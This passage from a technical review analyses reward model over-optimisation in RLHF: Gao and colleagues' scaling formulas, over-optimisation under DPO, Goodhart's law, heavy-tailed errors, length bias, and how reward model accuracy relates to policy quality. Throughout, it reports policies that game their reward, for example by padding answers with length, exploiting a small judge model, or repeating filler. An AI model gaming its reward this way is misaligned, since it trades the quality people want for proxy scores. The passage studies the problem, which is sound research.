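The bandit argument concerns random error. Option 3 gets a high reward because one labeller happened to prefer it, and further comparisons would probably correct that mistake, but not a preference that most labellers share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), for example, found that preference models favour wordy and heavily structured answers, and linked such biases to patterns in the models' training data. Zhu and colleagues accept that bias may contribute to both overfitting and over-optimisation.

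Over-optimisation also occurs when the labels contain no random error, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with deterministic gold labels. Poor coverage may have contributed even there, because a reward model can learn the wrong feature from a correct label. For example, if the only answer in verse won because it was more accurate, the model might learn to reward verse. Hong, Lee and colleagues propose in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the main cause is instead excessive variation in the size of the network's internal representations.

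## How true reward rises and then falls as the learned reward is optimised

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. A formula with two coefficients described the whole curve. Later researchers found the same shape in methods that train no separate reward model. A 2026 law relates the height of the peak to the number of comparisons.

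### Two formulas for the true reward

Most of the experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimised it against each proxy reward model by best-of-n sampling, and separately by PPO with the KL penalty switched off. They scaled the gold rewards to have a variance of 1.

One of their examples shows over-optimisation on a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters. Among 10 samples, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Gold scores for a single prompt fluctuate like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

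The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The square root is a natural choice because the divergence grows with the square of a small change. Shifting a normal distribution by δ standard deviations, for instance, produces a divergence of δ²/2 nats, so d is proportional to the shift. With R for the average gold reward, the two laws are

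best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α mainly controls how fast the true reward rises at first, and β controls how fast the gains erode. This β is not the penalty coefficient that many papers also call β. Both coefficients depend on the reward model, its training data and the optimisation method.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, not from theory. The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula, which they chose using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and which then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. Alternatives without this defect either extrapolated worse or needed a third coefficient.

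The best-of-n distances may also be too large. They come from the expression log n − (n − 1)/n, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model gives two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit. The expression is accurate when n samples are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is a safer assumption for long answers than for short ones.

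### Where the curves peak

The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

True reward peaks at d = α/(2β), though a caption in the paper wrongly gives this distance as the maximum score. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and the true reward there is 1.25. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt.

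For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, which are also invented, true reward peaks at 1.48 when d = 7.4, or 55 nats. The table shows both examples.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
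| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 1.39 |

In practice, best-of-n stops well before the middle of this table, since 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

The invented coefficients reflect a real difference between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the initial policy already writes. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty on divergence, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence is irrelevant to quality, because a policy can change its wording in ways that do not affect either reward model's score.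 A divergence of, say, 10 nats therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

Plotting the gold reward against the proxy reward instead makes the methods look more alike. Reinforcement learning at first gained less gold reward than best-of-n for the same proxy reward, but it peaked at a higher gold reward.

The proxy score kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d, while the gold reward levelled off and fell. A developer who watches only the proxy score therefore can't tell when the gold reward has peaked.

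### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true reward declined. In the best-of-n experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across all sizes, and β fell as the reward model grew. The peak distance in this case depends exponentially on β, so a small change in β can move the peak a lot. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises the true reward at the peak from 1.48 to 1.86.

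More data helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. The validation loss at 2,000 comparisons was 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing, and it fell to 0.655 at 8,000. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times was no substitute for new ones. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to cross the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention internal results that contradict this. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, so the researchers gave no law for data.

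Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. When the researchers replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. This is surprising, because a stronger policy might be expected to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by current standards.

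### What the KL penalty does

The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation, but in the experiments of Gao and colleagues it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. They trained policies against the same reward model with different penalties, and the gold reward at any given divergence was the same for all of them. A heavier penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

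They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead holds that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence but requires more training steps. Deciding between the two views requires a comparison in which the unpenalised policy is also stopped at a good moment, which most comparisons lack. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), for example, a PPO policy scored 40.2 with a penalty and 7.2 without one, but the penalised policy had moved 9 nats from its starting point and the unpenalised one 193. Stopping the unpenalised policy earlier might have worked as well as adding the penalty.

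Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, came closer to a fair test. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions and applied early stopping to every run. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the policies' answers with reference answers. The penalty still raised the win rate:

| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | Without penalty | With penalty |
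|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If a penalty were equivalent to early stopping, the last two columns would be about equal. Part of the difference may come from tuning, because the researchers searched for the best penalty strength at each size, while the unpenalised runs had no such setting. They also did not compare the policies at equal divergence, so the penalty may have helped by making training more stable. Even so, the equivalence that Gao and colleagues found does not seem to hold in every setting.

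The benefit of the penalty also depends on how easily a policy can exploit the reward. When a program checked the answers to school mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference at 1.5 billion. When a small language model judged the answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy ended at 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it. Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent developers have dropped the penalty when using rewards based on fixed rules.

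Another weakness of the penalty is that it measures distance from the initial policy, whereas the reward model is reliable near its training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes it hard to choose how strong the penalty should be. A penalty strong enough to keep a policy away from unfamiliar answers can also keep it from good answers that the reward model scores correctly.

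### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

A policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tried seven strengths of KL constraint and used GPT-4 to judge the policies' summaries against those in the dataset. As the constraint loosened and the policies moved further from the reference policy, the win rate rose and then fell.

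With loose constraints, the best policies appeared after only a quarter of the first epoch, well before reward models usually start to overfit.

The researchers compared DPO with two related methods, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three use the margin

x = (1/λ) × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))],

where w is the chosen answer, l is the rejected one and 1/λ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, as before. The margin is the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. The methods differ in the loss they apply to it:

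| Method | Loss | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−x)) | widens it without end |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | widens it up to 1, then leaves it alone |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | pulls it towards 1 from either side |

IPO over-optimised least, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though its loss stops widening the margin at 1, so the fall cannot be due only to hard labels making DPO widen the margin without limit. All three losses depend only on the margin between two answers, so none of them directly controls the probability the policy gives to answers outside the dataset.

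Policy size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter policies moved much further from the reference policy and their performance started to decline almost at once, while the largest policies were the most resistant to over-optimisation. The results are compatible because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, and larger reward models were more resistant in the earlier work too.

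Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the formula R = d(α − β log d) to their results, with GPT-4's win rate as R. This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The results therefore confirm that the true reward rises and then falls, but don't show which formula is correct. DPO and SLiC gave similar curves for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Anthropic's comparisons.

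The usual checks for overfitting can miss this decline. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with DPO on the Anthropic data and measured how accurately it identified the preferred answer in held-out comparisons. This accuracy kept improving while the policy's win rate against the reference policy peaked and then fell. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) likewise warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop DPO, because it is only loosely related to the quality of the policy's answers.

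He and colleagues also ran conventional RLHF on the same data, using GRPO. The learned reward and the win rate rose together, with no decline over the range they tested. The run may have ended before the win rate peaked, so this result is consistent with the earlier curves, but it shows that some optimisation of a learned reward can be harmless. Over the range tested, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at a given divergence.

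### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing law for data in September 2026. For M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, they propose that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit, so a developer can gain from further optimisation when K is well below log M, but only more comparisons will help when K is well above it.

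The proof uses a simplified model with a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The initial policy picks a suitable answer without any information about the rewards, so its expected reward is average. The proof concerns how much better a policy can do using M comparisons.

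The first limit comes from the divergence. A standard inequality in information theory implies that, for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With K = 8 nats, the average reward can therefore rise by at most 4 standard deviations. This matches the earlier normal distribution example, in which a shift of δ standard deviations requires δ²/2 nats.

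The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy has no information about the rest, which are average on expectation. About 2pM of the compared answers suit any given prompt. The policy can do no better than the best of these, and the largest of N normal rewards exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N). Hence

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

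This limit holds however the policy uses the comparisons, so within the model, better reward model training cannot overcome it. But real reward models learn about new answers from the features those answers share with old ones, an effect the model represents only crudely, through p.

To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once. With 100,000 comparisons, that is 447 answers. Noise-free labels give the complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K suitable answers at random from the ranked ones, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the best. This uses at most K nats. If the labels are noisy, the policy ranks the answers by their share of wins. Each answer appears in hundreds of comparisons, so the errors largely average out, and the loss from noise disappears as M grows. The gain is about σ√(2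 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). Since log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit for large datasets.

The true reward in this model levels off but never falls. In the proof, each answer's score is its expected true reward given all the comparisons, and optimising a correct expectation cannot lower the true reward on average. Optimising a trained reward model carries no such guarantee. The law therefore describes how high the true reward can rise, but the curves of Gao and colleagues are still needed to describe how it falls.

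### Testing the law

In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached.

For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3% and a straight line in M 57.1%. The results rule out the last two, but the evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range, where log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels but did not distinguish the two forms for the smallest.

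The researchers repeated the experiment for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter proxies with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This changed 33.6% of the labels, about twice the one in six estimated earlier for InstructGPT's labellers. The square-root form still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, although plain log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. So even when comparisons are very noisy, adding more of them keeps raising the achievable reward, with similar diminishing returns. The noise may still lower the reward, since the same pattern could occur with a lower peak at every M.

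Instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning, they reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt according to the formula for the optimal policy π_λ. The fits were about as good. Reweighting 8,192 samples cannot produce a divergence above log 8,192, or about 9 nats, so the law is untested at the much larger divergences that reinforcement learning can reach.

If the law holds, extra data increase the achievable gain only slightly. Going from 100,000 to a million comparisons raises log M from 11.5 to 13.8, which multiplies the gain by √(13.8/11.5), an increase of about 10%. Doubling the gain achievable with 100,000 comparisons would require log M to be four times as large, or 10²⁰ comparisons. The percentage increase is somewhat larger when p is small. If one answer in 100 suits a given prompt, log(pM) rises from 6.9 to 9.2 and the gain increases by about 15%. The fitted curves also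 include a constant, so the figure for an actual reward model could differ.

The same tenfold increase in data would justify raising the divergence budget by about log 10, or 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means ten times as many samples per prompt. This part of the law has less support than the rest. The experiments fitted the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurs, and the proof only places the useful budget between roughly half of log M and log M, so the increase could be as small as 1.2 nats. The proof also assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without any information about the answers' rewards, so it sets no limit for datasets that add comparisons of answers from a policy already trained on earlier comparisons.

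## Why a reward model that fits well can still be exploited

A policy can exploit a reward model that predicts unseen comparisons almost perfectly. Optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates, and these may be too rare, or too unlike the training data, to affect the validation loss. Overfitting causes only some of the errors that a policy exploits.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the law into four forms. In the regressional form, selecting for a high score partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In the extremal form, the relationship between score and true quality in ordinary cases no longer holds in extreme ones. In the causal form, the score depends on a feature that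 accompanies quality without producing it, so adding more of the feature does not improve quality. In the adversarial form, the policy manipulates the measure, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do.

### Random error slows the improvement

Suppose that the proxy score of an answer is its true reward X plus a random error Z that is unrelated to X, and that both follow normal distributions. If a policy selects answers by their proxy scores, then

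(expected gain in true reward) = (gain in proxy score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var is the variance and both gains start from the average. The fraction is the slope of the regression line that predicts X from X + Z. Because the error is independent, the covariance of X and X + Z is just Var(X), and dividing it by the variance of the proxy score gives the slope.

If X and Z have equal variances, the fraction is 1/2. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average, and the other point is luck.

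The fraction is always positive and does not change as selection gets stronger, so random error of this kind makes true reward rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. If the error has nine times the variance of the true reward, the fraction is 10% and the curve looks almost flat. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall in their curves must come from errors that break these assumptions or from another form of Goodhart's law. In their formulas, they attribute the gap between the slope of the proxy score and the coefficient α to random error. They expect the downward bend, which β controls, to come mostly from unfamiliar answers.

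In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) worked out what the same assumptions imply for accuracy. They solved their equations numerically, but there is also a simple formula. If the reward model misranks a fraction e of random pairs, a fraction cos²(πe) of the proxy gain is real.

| Accuracy against the true ranking | Share of the proxy gain that is real |
|---|---|
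| 60% | 10% |
| 65% | 21% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy alone did not predict over-optimisation, so random error is not the whole problem. Some pairs of gold and proxy models with similar accuracy behaved very differently under best-of-n sampling. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as the divergence grew, while with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy.

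### Unfamiliar answers

A reward model can learn a rule that is right for all its training data and wrong elsewhere. Suppose the true reward of an answer is 4L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words, and all the training answers have between 50 and 150 words. Within that range longer answers are always better, so a reward model that scores every answer as 2L ranks every training pair correctly. The gaps between its scores are also close to the true gaps, and for answers of 50 and 150 words both gaps are exactly 2.

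| Length in words | Learned reward, 2L | True reward, 4L − L² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 |
| 150 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 200 | 4 | 4 (peak) |
| 300 | 6 | 3 |
| 400 | 8 | 0 |
| 500 | 10 | −5 |

This reward model has not overfitted. Its validation loss is close to the minimum, and its accuracy is 100% with noise-free labels. Neither more data of the same kind nor softer labels would reveal the mistake. Yet a policy that keeps lengthening its answers passes the peak at 200 words and eventually does worse than before training.

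Gao and colleagues use a similar example and report that very long answers were a real problem in other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts. The explanation is still common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also argues that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards answers that the reward model's training data barely cover, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

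### Heavy-tailed errors

Random errors can also be harmful if a few of them are enormous. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty does not protect against such errors. For any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

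The policy does this by very occasionally giving answers that the reward model hugely overrates. Suppose that the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in every 100,000 answers, it gains at least as much with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. The true reward hardly changes, because nearly all answers are the same as before. With a light tail, such as a probability of exp(−t), either strategy would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

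Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in that case, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit, provided true reward has no upper bound.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested whether the scores of two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have light or heavy tails in practice. The tests scored tens of thousands of sequences, either random tokens or text written by a Llama chat model, and included a search for sequences with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. The highest-scoring sequence from the search was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

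The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the tests measured rewards, so the researchers could only infer the errors. Still, heavy tails do not seem to be the usual cause of over-optimisation in open reward models.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments were related to true reward. If errors are independent of true reward, a better answer is at least as likely to score highly as a worse one, so favouring high scores cannot reduce the average true reward below its starting level, whatever the error distribution. A policy that ends up worse than it started must therefore be exploiting errors that are larger, or more often positive, for bad answers.

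Such errors need not be biased. Suppose that 99% of the reference policy's answers are familiar to the reward model, which scores them exactly. Their true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% are unfamiliar, and each has a true reward of −1. The reward model's scores for these are right on average, but have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 3. This reward model ranks more than 99% of random pairs correctly. The table shows the result of keeping only answers above a minimum score.

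| Minimum score | Unfamiliar answers among those kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | −0.01 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.49 |
| 2 | 7% | 2.15 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.55 |
| 4 | 94% | −0.68 |
| 5 | 99.9% | −0.99 |

True reward rises, peaks and then falls below its starting level, even though the errors are random, light-tailed and zero on average. Very high scores are rare among familiar answers, so most answers with such scores are unfamiliar ones whose errors happen to be large and positive. About one answer in 2,000 scores above 4, so best-of-n sampling with a few thousand samples would reach the part of the curve where true reward declines.

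This is a milder version of the three-option example, in which option 3 got an extreme reward from a single comparison. It also links overfitting to over-optimisation, because fitting a few hard labels too closely can cause large errors on rarely compared answers.

### The taste for length

The best-studied systematic bias of reward models is a preference for long answers. Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train policies on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). They then grouped the answers by length and measured how much the learned reward had improved within each group.

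| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of the PPO policy over the initial policy | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the improvement in learned reward came from writing longer answers. For the test in the last row, the researchers discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained with a reward model.

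The extra length may still have been useful. Longer answers may contain more information, and a policy trained on length alone beat one that gave the longest of eight initial answers, even though its answers were shorter on two of the three datasets. The win rates come from language models acting as judges, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may also favour length. If they do, part of the measured improvement comes from the judges sharing the reward model's bias.

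Length bias was much weaker in the data than in the reward models. The longer answer was the preferred one in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, 60% of Stack comparisons and 63% of RLCD comparisons. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Length is easy to detect and helps a little in predicting the preferred answer in many comparisons, so a reward model can rely on it heavily when subtler signs of quality are hard to learn.

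Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward, and the resulting policy beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time with much shorter answers. On WebGPT, it also removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing the data can therefore work well, but a reward model may have learned little besides length from the labels, or may still learn the length bias in another way.

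Reward models can also have biases unrelated to length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### Does a lower validation loss make a reward model safer?

Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even with noise-free labels, so it can occur without label noise. Their result doesn't show that it can occur without overfitting, because a reward model can also overfit correct labels by learning details of the training answers that happen to predict them. Noise does seem to make the problem worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a similar design with open models and reports that the fall in gold reward was hard to observe under best-of-n without noise. To make the fall more visible, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons.

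A more direct test would vary the amount of overfitting and measure the effect on the policy. Gao and colleagues came close when they trained reward models for four epochs on the same 2,000 comparisons. They were checking whether small datasets gave poor results only because training ended after too few steps.

| Training data | Epochs | Validation loss | Gold reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
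| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 | baseline |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 | no change |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 | substantially higher |

The last two runs both processed 8,000 comparisons in total, so the number of different comparisons mattered, not the number of training steps. The validation loss fell slightly with the extra epochs, so these reward models had not overfitted in the sense of a rising loss. They had also barely learned anything, so the experiment cannot show what overfitting does to a policy.

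Gao and colleagues also suggested that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They plotted validation loss against the gold reward from best-of-1,000 sampling and called the resulting support weak. The plot combined small and large reward models trained on very different amounts of data, so it shows at most that large differences in loss matter.

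Small differences in validation loss may not affect whether a reward model is over-optimised. In the ensemble experiments, five reward models had the same size and the same noise-free training data, and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. The model with the highest validation loss did not suffer over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did. Five models are too few for a reliable correlation, but the result fits the example of the rare, unfamiliar answers, in which chance errors on 1% of answers decided the outcome while hardly affecting the average.

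In the same work, a policy trained by PPO against a single reward model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle. It named the right one, then repeated several times that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The researchers think the reward model had learned to favour long answers regardless of content.

### Accuracy and the quality of the policy

Accuracy should be a better guide than loss, because overconfidence does not affect it. Wen and colleagues tested this with ten reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each trained on data with a different share of reversed labels. They treated each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy with the gain from optimising the gold model directly.

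The correlation between accuracy and this relative gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that accuracy explained, about 57% for best-of-n and 41% for PPO, so accuracy was useful but far from sufficient for predicting the gain. The experiment may overstate how well accuracy predicts the gain, since the reward models differed mainly in how much label noise they were trained on and shared the same starting model.

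Wen and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Its rank correlation with the relative gain was 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy on the same test data. Overconfidence, the most consistent effect of overfitting, is a calibration error, so this is evidence that it is also the effect that harms the policy least.

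Malik and colleagues found a stronger link for best-of-n. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven other benchmarks. But they sampled only 16 answers per prompt, which gives a divergence of at most 1.8 nats. A policy still gives ordinary answers at that divergence, so the experiment tested whether reward models can recognise good answers more than whether they withstand heavy optimisation.

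The link between benchmark score and policy quality was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies by PPO with 17 of the reward models. Above a moderate level, a better benchmark score made little difference. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good policies. A reward model built on a different starting model from the policy often gave poor results despite a high score. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their results show how good each policy became but not whether it later declined.

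Two other papers report that higher reward model accuracy can accompany worse policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of RLHF. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained small T5 language models to answer questions, using reward models whose own training had been stopped at many different points. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, and the researchers attribute this to overfitting in the most accurate ones.

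The evidence for that explanation is weak. Chen and colleagues evaluated the policies with other reward models, which were 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best models under test. A policy could therefore score well by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. They also chose the best results from a large grid of runs, where a reward model in the middle of the range can easily come out ahead by chance.

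Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, better explain why an accurate reward model can still be a poor one to train on. A policy learns from differences between the scores of the answers it samples. If a reward model ranks all of them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the training signal is weak and learning is slow. They prove a lower limit on the time needed for a given gain in reward. This limit scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles it.

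In the main experiment, the researchers put all the reward scores on a common scale, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models. A larger reward model supplied the true reward. The proxy reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. The researchers also built a reward function that ranked all answers correctly but left only small gaps between the scores of typical answers.

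| Reward used for training | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy trained only on the public dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking with small gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

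The artificial reward function, which ranked outputs perfectly but with small gaps between their rewards, raised true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate proxies. During the first couple of epochs, one proxy even worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.51 for accuracy on the public dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial reward function, which is perfectly accurate but was designed to be slow to learn from. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

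Accuracy matters more as training continues. Razin and colleagues found that true reward levelled off sooner, and could then decline, when the policy was trained on a proxy instead of the true reward. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a smaller divergence. So variance largely determines how fast a policy improves at first, while accuracy helps determine how much it can improve in total.

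The table also shows that accuracy on a fixed dataset can hide a weakness. The proxy trained only on public data ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy it had to train. Reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. However, Wen and colleagues found that testing reward models on answers from the policy's starting model did not consistently improve predictions of the trained policy's performance. For PPO, the most informative tests compared highly ranked answers with middling ones, which suggests that accuracy among good answers matters most once the policy has improved.

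### How much a cure for overfitting could achieve

The benefit depends on which errors the remedy removes. Correcting only overconfidence would help little, because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The low correlations for calibration error are consistent with this.

Preventing a reward model from learning wrong labels should help more, because it improves the ranking. Under the assumptions of the first table, the gain in true reward at a given strength of selection is proportional to cos(πe), where e is the share of misranked pairs. Raising accuracy from 70% to 75% would then increase this gain by about 20%, but would not by itself prevent the later fall in true reward.

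Reducing errors on rarely compared answers could bring the largest benefit. In the example where 1% of answers are unfamiliar, reducing the standard deviation of their errors from 3 to 1 would remove the fall in true reward, but would raise accuracy on random pairs by less than one percentage point. A method that keeps rarely compared answers from getting extreme scores could therefore greatly reduce over-optimisation while hardly improving the validation results. This is the strongest argument for a remedy like iterative data smoothing, and the reason to judge it by the policies it produces as well as by its validation loss.

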